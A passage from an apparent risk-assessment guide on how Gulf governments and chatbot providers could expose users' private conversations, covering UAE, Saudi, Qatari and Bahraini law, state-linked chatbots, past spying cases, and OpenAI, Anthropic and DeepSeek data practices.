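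Article 2 also excludes "government data", which the law doesn't define. The law firm CMS presumes that the term includes government data held by third parties. If so, a chatbot that a private contractor runs for a ministry might be exempt, even though it would look like an ordinary app to the user. The law's protections also depend on executive regulations, which the cabinet was supposed to issue within six months. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, companies have six months to comply after those regulations are published, so an assessor should confirm that the regulations have been published before relying on any right in the law.

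Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025) has a more precise exception. Article 15 forbids companies to disclose personal data except on six grounds, one of which is a request from a public entity for security purposes, in the public interest, or to meet the requirements of another law or a court. Article 16 prohibits disclosure in certain cases, such as when it would endanger someone or violate another person's privacy, but it applies to only four of the six grounds, which do not include requests from public entities. If the woman lived in Riyadh and agreed to share her chats with a researcher, Article 16 could still block the disclosure to protect her partner, but it could not block a request from the security service for the same chats.

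The Saudi definition of sensitive data covers health, beliefs, criminal convictions and whether someone's parents are unknown, but it doesn't mention sexual life. Under Article 35, anyone who discloses sensitive data to harm a person faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million riyals ($800,000). Because of this omission, an employee who told a woman's brother about her relationship might escape that penalty, though Article 36 provides a separate fine for other violations.

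### How officials can demand a log

The Saudi data law permits a company to answer requests from the authorities but doesn't compel it to. The power to compel comes mainly from criminal procedure. Under the Saudi criminal procedure law of 2013, the head of the public prosecution can order the seizure of correspondence and the recording of phone calls. The order must give reasons and lasts up to ten days, but it can be renewed. These are real limits, but the decision rests with the prosecution rather than an independent court. The law also predates today's chatbots, so it is uncertain whether a stored conversation with one would count as correspondence.

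The UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* lets the authorities order websites to remove illegal content and internet companies to block it, but it contains no express power to demand stored conversations or decryption keys. Investigators have other powers. The criminal procedure code of 1992 let prosecutors seize correspondence and record communications with the Attorney General's approval. A new code replaced it in 2023, so a local lawyer should confirm the current wording.

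As in China and Russia, officials can trace a phone number to a name. The UAE and Saudi Arabia require an identity document to buy a SIM card, and Saudi Arabia also takes a fingerprint. If the chatbot is foreign, officials first need someone to disclose which number the account uses.

Both countries do poorly on the four tests in the first section. Prosecutors can approve access without a judge, a local company has no clear way to contest a demand, and users have no dependable right to find out about one. Article 9 of the Saudi data law even requires companies to deny people access to their own data where access would threaten security, harm the kingdom's reputation or prevent the detection of a crime. Article 31 makes companies record which entities receive personal data, but users can't inspect those records as the regulator can. Neither data law requires anyone to publish the number of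 demands, so most users have only the figures from foreign providers, which the next section examines.

### The financial free zones

The UAE government set up two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), to attract foreign banks and investors, who prefer contracts and courts modelled on English law. A federal law of 2004 exempts such zones from federal civil and commercial law, so each wrote its own, including a data protection law. The federal data law therefore does not apply to companies in any free zone with its own data protection law.

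The 2004 law did not exempt the financial free zones from federal criminal law. Police investigating a crime can therefore pursue evidence held by a company in the Dubai International Financial Centre, and every offence in the United Arab Emirates' cybercrime law applies to people there. Abu Dhabi Global Market publishes the cybercrime law on its own website.

The zones give a company slightly more room to contest a request for data. Under Article 28 of the DIFC's 2020 data law, a company that receives a request from a public authority should check whether it is valid and proportionate and, where practicable, get written assurances about how the authority will treat the data. A provider with a good lawyer could use this to narrow a demand from a year of chats to a single week, but would find it harder to refuse outright.

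The assessor needs the legal name and place of registration of the company that holds the log, because a Dubai address alone is little help in determining which rules apply. Many foreign technology companies have their offices in Dubai Internet City, a non-financial free zone where the federal data law applies. A sales office there may have no access to data that its parent company keeps in Ireland or the United States.

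### Sending data abroad

Neither data law requires all personal data to stay in the country. Articles 22 and 23 of the UAE law allow transfers to countries with adequate protection, and to others under a suitable contract or with the user's explicit consent, provided the transfer doesn't conflict with the public or security interest. Article 29 of the Saudi law allows transfers for listed purposes if they don't harm national security, go somewhere with adequate protection and involve as little data as possible. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the Saudi data authority added a regulation on transfers and a set of standard contract terms in 2024.

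Both laws also cover companies abroad that process residents' data. OpenAI may therefore have duties under Saudi law to a user in Riyadh, although Saudi police have no power to enter its offices in San Francisco.

Health data are the main exception. The UAE's 2019 law on health technology generally forbids storing information about care provided in the country abroad or sending it there, so the logs of a Dubai clinic's chatbot will probably be in the UAE. If a patient asks ChatGPT about an HIV test instead, the clinic's rules don't cover the record, which may be stored abroad.

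The Saudi rules are still changing. Saudi regulators issued three draft consultations on the data law in the months before July 2026, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

### When the disclosure is the evidence

Several of the UAE's speech offences require publication, but others don't, at least as worded. The table lists four that could apply to what people tell chatbots. A dirham is worth about 27 US cents, and "temporary imprisonment" in UAE law means three to fifteen years.

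| Article of the UAE cybercrime law | Conduct | Publication needed? | Penalty | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Giving any person or body information that is not cleared for circulation and would harm the UAE's interests or reputation | No | Temporary imprisonment | A nurse asks a foreign chatbot about an outbreak her hospital has not announced |
| 25 | Mocking or damaging the reputation of the state, its founding leaders or national public figures | Yes | Up to five years and a fine | A user posts a chatbot's joke about a ruler |
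| 37 | Offending Islam or another protected religion, or promoting sin | No | Prison, a fine of 250,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both; up to seven years for opposing Islam or insulting God | A user who has lost her faith ridicules a ritual |
| 43 | Insulting someone, or attributing to them a quality that exposes them to punishment or contempt | No | Prison, a fine of 250,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both | A user writes that a named colleague is gay |

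A defence lawyer would argue that nobody can insult a colleague to a machine, and that Article 22 targets people who pass information to organisations, not people who ask for advice. Both arguments are reasonable. A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot company is an organisation, and that its staff may read what the nurse typed. The wording allows either view, and much depends on whether the authorities want to bring a case.

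Article 43 can affect people who never used the service. If the user names her colleague, the log could be evidence against him for his relationship and against her for describing it.

Under Article 61 of the cybercrime law, a court may reduce or waive an offender's punishment, at the Attorney General's request, if the offender provides information that exposes other people's offences under the same law. An officer holding an embarrassing log could therefore present informing on friends as a legitimate way to reduce or avoid punishment. Article 42 criminalises online extortion, which should deter private blackmailers, but a victim whose secret is itself illegal will hesitate to report one.

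Other laws define most sexual and religious offences. The next table adds Qatar and Bahrain and shows the law as of 2025. Penal codes in the region change often, so an assessor should check the current text before advising anyone.

| Disclosure | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relationship | Sex between men is a crime; the main article doesn't name sex between women, but morality offences could apply | A crime under judges' reading of Islamic law, with penalties up to death | Up to seven years for sex between men | Not a crime between consenting adults, though police have used vague morality offences |
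| Sex outside marriage | At least six months, but only if a husband or guardian complains | A crime, with penalties up to death for married people | Up to seven years | Adultery is a crime if the spouse complains |
| Leaving Islam | Not a named offence in the 2021 penal code, but Article 37 of the cybercrime law may cover how the person describes it | A capital offence in principle | A capital offence in principle | No named offence; insulting religion is a crime |
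| Insulting the ruler | Up to five years under Article 25, if published | Five to ten years under the 2017 counter-terrorism law, for portraying the king or crown prince as bringing religion or justice into disrepute | Up to five years | One to seven years |

Saudi Arabia has no comprehensive penal code for these offences, so judges have wide discretion and a user can't look up the likely sentence. One written offence, Article 6 of the 2007 cybercrime law, fits chatbots unusually well. It sets a prison term of up to five years for producing, preparing, transmitting or storing material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. A user who writes erotic fiction with a companion chatbot has arguably produced and transmitted such material, even without showing it to another person.

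Saudi courts have punished people for online activity even when their audience was very small. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on X and activity on YouTube. Human Rights Watch found that his two X accounts had ten followers in total. An appeals court overturned the sentence, and he was retried in 2024 and sentenced to 30 years in prison. His posts were public, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a private chat.

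The UAE's rule on complaints can help some users. A man who tells a chatbot about an affair with an unmarried woman can be prosecuted for the sex only if a husband or guardian complains, so his family is a greater danger than the police. But most UAE residents are foreigners, whom the authorities can deport. For the woman's partner, the loss of her residence permit could be worse than a short sentence, and an official could cause that loss with much weaker evidence than a court would need.

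### Hiding and deleting conversations

Article 10 of the United Arab Emirates' cybercrime law makes it an offence to disguise a network address, as a VPN does, "with the intention of committing or to preventing detection of a crime". The penalty is temporary imprisonment, a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams ($136,000 to $545,000), or both. Using a VPN to reach an employer's network is not an offence under this article, but using one to hide a relationship that is itself a crime might be, because the article doesn't limit which crimes it covers.

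Article 16 treats encryption similarly, but it covers only people who use encryption or other tools to commit or conceal crimes defined in the cybercrime law itself. It should not apply to hiding a relationship that only the penal code prohibits, but it may apply to hiding a chat that insults religion.

Deleting chats can itself create legal risk. Article 18 punishes people responsible for an online account who conceal or tamper with digital evidence of a cybercrime in order to impede investigators. Because the offence requires that intent, a user who routinely deletes her chats every week is in a much better position than one who only starts deleting them when the police call. Any chats that remain can be strong evidence, because Article 65 gives electronic evidence the same force as physical forensic evidence.

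### Qatar and Bahrain

Qatar adopted its data protection law in 2016, before its larger neighbours. The law exempts government bodies from several of its main duties when they process data to protect national security, international relations or the state's economic interests, or to investigate crimes. Like the UAE, Qatar has a financial centre with separate data rules.

Qatar's 2014 cybercrime law states providers' duties more explicitly than the UAE's does, which makes them easier to establish. Providers must keep subscribers' details for a year and give investigators the information they need. Investigators can also require a provider to preserve traffic data and content for 90 days.

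Qatar also has one of the region's closest precedents for the misuse of intimate records. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that officers of the Preventive Security Department had arrested LGBT people, forced them to unlock their phones and taken screenshots of private pictures and chats. A Qatari official denied the allegations. The chats were with other people, but officers could have opened a chatbot app on the same phones just as easily, wherever its servers were.

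Bahrain's 2018 data law excludes data that the defence force, the Interior Ministry and other security bodies process for national security. The country's sexual offences are much narrower, as the table shows, so a record of the woman's relationship would be a weaker basis for prosecution in Manama than in Doha. The record could still be used for blackmail, since her family might react the same way in either city.

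### State-linked chatbots

Saudi Arabia has its own general assistant, HUMAIN Chat, which launched on phones and the web on 25 August 2025. In its announcement, HUMAIN (2025) describes the service as compliant with the Saudi data law and "hosted end-to-end on HUMAIN infrastructure in the Kingdom". The app understands spoken Arabic in several dialects and can search the web. According to Arab News' *Saudi-owned Arabic app HUMAIN Chat launches in Kingdom*, the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, owns all of HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched.

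Local hosting removes most of the obstacles a foreign provider presents, such as the need for a treaty request. The data law defines a public entity as any ministry or public authority "or any affiliated entity". That may include HUMAIN, which the sovereign fund wholly owns, though the law doesn't settle whether a commercial subsidiary counts. If it does, HUMAIN could process its own users' conversations for security purposes without their consent under Article 6, and collect more data about them from other sources under Article 10.

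Supervision is also a weak point. The Saudi Data and AI Authority oversees the data law, and according to HUMAIN, a centre under the same authority developed the earlier versions of the app's language model. A regulator may struggle to police a national project it helped start. In its launch announcement, HUMAIN called on "every citizen" to use the app and help improve it, so it is worth checking whether the company trains on conversations.

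In September 2026 HUMAIN announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, as TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports. MiniMax also makes the companion app Xingye. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partners. Where the conversations go depends on who runs the model, as with the Russian models built on DeepSeek. If MiniMax hosts it or gives remote support, Chinese law may matter too.

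The company is still expanding. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced a December rollout of its AI products and plans to launch a service called HUMAIN+ in 2027.

The UAE has had a similar service in Jais Chat. The app's privacy policy, Core42's *Jais*, identifies the app's operator as part of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. An official who wanted access to the chats would therefore not be asking an independent company, though this doesn't prove that anyone in government reads them.

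State ownership may also make it harder for an insider to speak out. The UAE's cybercrime law treats a company as a government entity if the state holds at least 25% of it, and Article 7 punishes leaking such an entity's confidential data with at least seven years in prison. An engineer at such a company who revealed that officers were searching users' chats would risk that sentence.

### American data centres in the Gulf

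American companies are building some of their largest foreign data centres in the UAE. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi whose first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. Microsoft has run cloud data centres in the country since 2019. Saudi Arabia's data centre capacity is growing from a smaller base. Its communications ministry, MCIT (2026), reports a rise from less than 80 megawatts to more than 440.

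A data centre in Abu Dhabi doesn't necessarily hold the conversations of people in Abu Dhabi. A company may use it to train models or to answer questions from users in India, and keep the logs elsewhere. An assessor should ask where the provider stores the log and where the model processes the message. If only the processing is local, the readable text is in the country for a few seconds. That is long enough for someone who controls the machine to copy it, but a search under a warrant the next day may find nothing.

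In November 2025 OpenAI added the UAE to the places where eligible business customers can store their ChatGPT data, but it did not offer this option for personal accounts. An employee in Dubai might therefore have her work chats stored in the UAE and her private ones in the United States, in two accounts that look almost identical on her screen. If she confides in the work account because it is already open, local officials and her employer can reach those chats more easily than they could reach her private ones.

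An American owner still makes a difference, because its lawyers can insist on proper legal process and the encryption keys may be outside the country. But the company will weigh any refusal to hand over data against the risk to its local staff, licences and billions of dollars in equipment. US authorities can also demand the data, since American law covers data that American companies control abroad.

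### Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country where another country's law governs the data. Estonia opened the first one in Luxembourg to keep copies of its state records safe from attack. Saudi Arabia wants to apply the idea commercially. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025), the country's communications regulator released a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under a foreign country's legal protection. The public could comment until 14 May.

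CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes three kinds of hub. A Private Hub would be for a foreign government's own use. In an Extended Hub, an operator would host data and services under an agreement backed by the foreign state. A Virtual Hub comes closest to an ordinary cloud service. A company in Saudi Arabia would host its customers' content, and the law of a designated foreign state would govern that content.

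The arrangement could protect a French company that rents servers in Riyadh. It would probably do less for the woman if she were a Saudi citizen using a chatbot hosted there. CMS describes the aim as keeping data under the jurisdiction of the data owner's home country, which in her case would be Saudi Arabia. She might benefit if the "owner" were the foreign company that runs the chatbot.

The Saudi government could also withdraw the protection. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the cabinet could end an arrangement in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the other country ended. The hub's legal protection would then normally last another 120 days so that customers could move their data. That is enough time to copy a database, but perhaps not to find a new host and rebuild a service. The government could begin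 this process during a political crisis, when users would need the protection most.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reported that the Saudi draft had not become law. It is unsafe to rely on it unless the official gazette has published the final text, which would take effect 60 days later. Bahrain already has a similar law, a 2018 decree on cloud services that applies foreign law to data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres. Like the Saudi draft, the decree is aimed at customers abroad, not residents.

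### Saudi agents inside Twitter

The best-documented case of a Gulf state reaching data held by a foreign provider involved the provider's own employees. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo had managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah had been an engineer whose job did not require him to look at users' personal data.

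According to prosecutors, Alzabarah accessed the data of more than 6,000 Twitter accounts in 2015, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had requested through the company's emergency procedure. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can expose the owner of an anonymous account. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, after Twitter confronted him.

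In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who ran an anonymous satirical account, to 20 years in prison. His family believe that this spying operation exposed him, but the prosecution in San Francisco did not establish that link. The San Francisco conviction is therefore strong evidence of the spying but much weaker evidence of what happened to any one user.

The case shows the risk of relying too heavily on where a foreign chatbot's servers are located. A provider's rules for government requests, however strict, do not protect users from an employee who bypasses them. Today's providers may have better internal controls than Twitter had in 2015. But conversation logs would also be more valuable than the data Alzabarah took, because he mostly obtained identifying details, while an insider at a chatbot company might read about users' fears.

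### The ToTok messenger

ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, spread quickly in the UAE in 2019, partly because the country blocked calls through WhatsApp and Skype. That December The New York Times reported that the UAE government was using the app to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on its own investigation. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, and its makers denied the allegation.

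The security researcher Patrick Wardle examined the app for the newspaper and found no hidden malicious code. It did what it claimed to do, which included uploading users' contacts. The allegation could still be true, because a government with access to the company's servers would not need to infect anyone's phone. Inspecting a chatbot app likewise can't reveal who reads the conversation logs.

The evidence about ToTok is weaker than in the Twitter case, because the officials were anonymous and no court tested their account. The case is relevant to chatbots partly because of who owned ToTok. The Associated Press found company records listing G42 as its sole shareholder, and G42 is also the group behind Jais Chat and a partner in Stargate UAE. G42 has changed since then, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement that includes security commitments.

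ToTok also shows how a state can steer people towards a service without forcing them to use it. If WhatsApp calls had worked, fewer residents would have needed the app. A government could do the same with chatbots by blocking foreign ones or making a local one the only way to reach public services.

Neither the Twitter nor the ToTok case involved chatbot logs. It is still unknown whether a Gulf security service has ever used such logs, and users there have to plan for the possibility without knowing how likely it is.

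## Reading a provider's privacy policy and transparency report

Laws determine what officials may demand from a provider, but how much they would get depends on what data the provider keeps and how it responds to demands. The best public evidence of both is usually the provider's own privacy policy and transparency report, though the company decides what to leave out of them.

### The order of reading

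Six questions cover most of what an assessor needs.

1. Which company controls the data?
2. Where does it store them?
3. How long does it keep them?
4. Who reviews conversations?
5. When does it give them to the authorities?
6. Does it tell the user?

The early answers affect how useful the later ones are. A promise to notify users is of little use if the log is stored in Moscow and a security service can search it without the company's knowledge.

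The answer to the first question may depend on where the user lives. OpenAI serves residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company and most other users through an American one. Irish police need a judicially authorised order to get data from the Irish company, and other governments normally have to go through Irish legal process. If the woman from the earlier sections lives in Dubai, her contract is presumably with the American company, so US law governs her chats. An Emirati demand made without a treaty request must meet the human rights condition described in the first section and be one that could compel a company in the UAE, so an informal letter from an officer should fail.

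Retention periods need checking against current lawsuits. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company's duty under a US court order to keep deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the Times was still demanding that it keep some data from April to September of that year. A user who deleted a chat that summer can't rely on its being erased within the usual 30 days.

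OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, but if a court has imposed secrecy, it notifies them only once the order expires. So a user who has heard nothing may still be under investigation. The notice could also expose the woman if her brother can read the inbox linked to her account.

### OpenAI's request figures

A content request is for the conversations themselves, while a non-content request is only for account data or metadata. OpenAI received eight content requests in the first half of 2024 and 13 in the second half, when it disclosed the contents of 17 accounts. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 content requests and disclosed the contents of 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026 but does not include the number of accounts whose contents OpenAI disclosed.

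| Period | Content requests | Answered | Accounts | Non-content requests | Answered | Emergency requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 11 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 0 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 1 | 1 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 10 | 1 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 146 | – | – | 620 | – | 28 | – |

The table lacks figures for the first half of 2025, so the almost sixfold rise in content requests, from 13 to 75, spans a full year. Content requests nearly doubled in the next six months, bringing the increase to elevenfold over 18 months.

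User growth can explain only a little of the recent rise in content requests. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports 800 million weekly users in November 2025, and OpenAI (2026) reports more than 900 million the following May. The number of users rose by about 12%, while content requests rose by 95%. A better explanation may be that police have learned what data they can get. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) predicted this, noting that requests to Google multiplied once investigators knew it could supply search and location histories.

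"Answered" means OpenAI disclosed some data. The other 17% of content requests in late 2025 were not necessarily refused, because the police may have withdrawn a request or the account may have held nothing. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons.

The emergency figures are more relevant to someone worried about an authoritarian government, because emergency requests don't go through a court. Saudi police used Twitter's emergency procedure to ask about accounts that a Saudi agent inside the company also looked up. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but ten requests are too few to show how strict the company is, and nothing indicates that any came from the Gulf.

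### The average user and the targeted one

OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, or about one account for every 9.5 million of its 800 million weekly users. If it complied with the same share of requests in early 2026, with the same number of accounts per request, it disclosed the contents of about 164 accounts, or one for every 5.5 million weekly users. Both ratios are rough because one person can have several accounts and more people use ChatGPT over six months than in any one week.

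The average is accurate enough to show that OpenAI was not disclosing chats in bulk in response to the requests it counts. It is a poor guide to the risk for someone the police already suspect. Suppose that one million of the 800 million users were under criminal investigation, and that 80 of the 84 accounts belonged to them. Their risk would be one in 12,500, while everyone else's would be about one in 200 million. This split is hypothetical, but the published figures would fit a much more uneven one equally well.

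For a targeted user, two other probabilities matter more. No company can publish the first, which is the chance that investigators think of asking for the user's data. The second is the chance that a request succeeds, which was 83% for content requests in late 2025. Each successful request produced data from 1.4 accounts on average, which is consistent with police already knowing whose chats they want. In the woman's case, her brother's complaint would change her risk more than another hundred million people joining ChatGPT.

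### Comparing Anthropic

The second half of 2025 is the latest period for which both companies' full request reports can be compared. The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's report.

| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Content requests | 75, of which 62 answered | 2, both answered |
| Accounts in content requests | 84 whose data OpenAI disclosed | 8 that the requests covered |
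| Non-content requests | 224, of which 146 answered | 20, of which 7 answered |
| Emergency requests | 10, of which 1 answered | 0 |
| Preservation requests | No figure | 7, covering 29 accounts |
| US national security demands | 0–249 | 0–99, for the whole of 2024 |

Anthropic's numbers may be much smaller only because fewer people use Claude or because investigators think of it less often, so they aren't evidence that Claude is safer to confide in. Anthropic also answered a lower share of non-content requests, 35% against 65%. This might reflect stricter lawyers, but 20 requests are a small sample, and Anthropic doesn't explain why 13 of them produced nothing. The account figures also measure slightly different things, as the table shows.

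Preservation requests, which make a company keep data while the police seek a warrant, are worth publishing because a user could delete every chat and the company would still have a copy for the police. More than three times as many Claude accounts were subject to preservation requests as to content requests.

### Warrants for prompts

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data, which Brewster (2025) reported on for Forbes in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*. This appears to be the case from the first section in which a suspect shared his prompts with an undercover agent, although Abdalla says the agent worked for the FBI and Pfefferkorn says Homeland Security Investigations. The suspect allegedly ran several child-abuse websites.

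According to Pfefferkorn, the government asked OpenAI to identify the account behind two distinctive prompts and their replies, and to provide the user's other conversations, name, address and payment details. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. heise online's *Precedent* reports that the investigators did not depend on the spreadsheet in the end.

This is the first known warrant of its kind, but there may have been earlier ones. OpenAI had already answered six content requests in early 2024, more than a year before this warrant became public. Courts often seal warrants while a case is open, so the cases in the table are published late, and only some of them are public.

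Like Abdalla, Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because the prompts could point to only one user. But she worries about broader warrants, such as those police have served on Google to identify everyone who searched for a certain term. Under OpenAI's policy, a request must identify the accounts "unambiguously". It is unclear how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that matches 500 accounts, or whether it can search all its logs for a given prompt. If it can, that matters well beyond the United States, because a foreign government or an insider could want the same search.

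The legal basis of the warrant requirement is also less settled than OpenAI's policy suggests. The Stored Communications Act regulates how US police obtain messages from online services, but Congress passed it in 1986, long before chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, notes that the agent's affidavit cited this statute, which suggests that the government thinks it covers prompts, but calls the affidavit "kind of cagey". If courts ruled that the statute doesn't cover prompts, users would depend more on the US Constitution and on OpenAI's policy. OpenAI can rewrite its policy, and it is doubtful how far the Constitution protects a foreigner in Riyadh.

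### What the request counts leave out

OpenAI doesn't break its request figures down by country, so readers can't tell whether all 75 content requests in late 2025 came from American police or some came from the Gulf. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, does report disclosure requests from EU member states by country, as EU law requires. A figure for the United Arab Emirates would be more useful to a user in Dubai than OpenAI's worldwide total.

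OpenAI may report secret national security demands only as a range. The US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to demand conversations, and national security letters to demand limited information about a user's identity. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported a combined total of 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. The true number of demands could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of ordinary content requests. OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts in response to ordinary requests, but the total could be as high as 333 if every secret demand sought and produced conversations. Anthropic reports these orders a year late, so its range of 0–99 covers 2024.

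A range that starts at zero does not suggest that the company has received an order. Some companies are more forthcoming. Automattic, for example, has reported "None" for consecutive six-month periods, which tells its users more about those periods than a range would.

The counts also exclude demands from private litigants. OpenAI (2026) handles civil demands for user data through a separate process, and in November 2025 The New York Times was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its copyright suit. By comparison, OpenAI's figures show that governments obtained the contents of 84 accounts in six months. Apple's report, by contrast, covers American private parties as well as governments.

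A company's count of government requests doesn't include searches made through direct access, such as Russia's SORM system, nor does it include theft or access by insiders. The published figures are therefore most useful when the provider holds the only copy of the conversations, in a country where officials have to ask the provider for it.

### Reports to police on the company's own initiative

OpenAI also gives information to the authorities without being asked. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse that passes them on to police. That is about 870 for every content request. OpenAI explains in an earlier report that each may include information about the user as well as the material itself, and that several can concern the same person.

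Most such reports probably have little to do with what users confess to a chatbot. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same period, and 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images (Anthropic, 2026). Only 193 fell into the category that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. A woman's account of her relationship with another adult would not fit any of these categories.

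Reports about violence are more relevant to intimate disclosure, because angry or desperate people may describe violence to a chatbot that they would never commit. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) says the company told police or other authorities about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September. That is more than the number of content requests it received in the previous six months. OpenAI did not give the countries, the outcomes or figures for earlier quarters.

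A chat can reach a foreign government without any government demanding it. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and, through his lawyer, still denied guilt after his release. The lawyer also objected that OpenAI had supplied only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether the exchange read as fiction. In Florida, OpenAI's report to the FBI led to the arrest of a man who had described a plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

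OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to police after failing to report one who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had banned the user's account in June 2025 but judged that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account to police today. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a risk imminent. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the case called for more openness from chatbot companies.

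The episode shows why policies shouldn't be read too literally. OpenAI still describes its threshold as an "imminent and credible" risk, but those words now cover more conversations than they did in June 2025. The woman's furious message about her brother is now more likely to qualify. The change may also affect old conversations. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister expected the company to re-examine cases it had already flagged, though OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

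None of this shows that OpenAI has referred anyone to police in China, Russia or the Gulf. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, might help settle the question, but the company hasn't promised figures by country. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence, and may suspend accounts where this happens repeatedly.

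Anthropic's request tables have no row for such referrals. In an opinionated blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two within six weeks and criticises the lack of a published threshold. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the police can receive information even when a provider reports zero emergency requests.

### DeepSeek

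DeepSeek answers the first two questions unusually plainly. Companies in Hangzhou and Beijing offer the service, and the current privacy policy, dated 22 December 2025, states that they "directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China". *DeepSeek and the China data question*, by Christakis, quotes this passage and notes that DeepSeek gives Europeans no option to store their data elsewhere. The Chinese duties to assist police and intelligence agencies therefore apply to the log as soon as the user writes it.

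The contents of earlier versions are harder to establish. Christakis writes that the December 2024 policy did not state where the company stored data, but a longer study that he wrote with a colleague describes the policy at the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough as openly disclosing storage in China. An assessor should save a dated copy of any policy that matters, because companies replace their policies with little notice.

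A privacy policy is better evidence of what a company reserves the right to do than of what it does. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts how South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to ByteDance, without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its policy. DeepSeek blocked new transfers from 10 April 2025. In the same policy, DeepSeek claimed the right to collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", but it told the regulator that it had never done so.

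In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, containing more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. Anyone who found it, including a foreign intelligence agency, could have read it without a warrant or help from an insider. No evidence shows that an intelligence agency did, but the conversations were still exposed, and no assurance about government requests could have prevented that.

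Christakis finds that DeepSeek has provided no transparency about possible access by Chinese authorities. Users can't learn from its documents how often the state requests data or how the company responds, and they have no reason to expect notice of a request.

### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. It asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025, and the company replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website still worked, and on 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force a year later.

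South Korea got better results. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, agreed to delete the data it had transferred, and resumed its service on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement.

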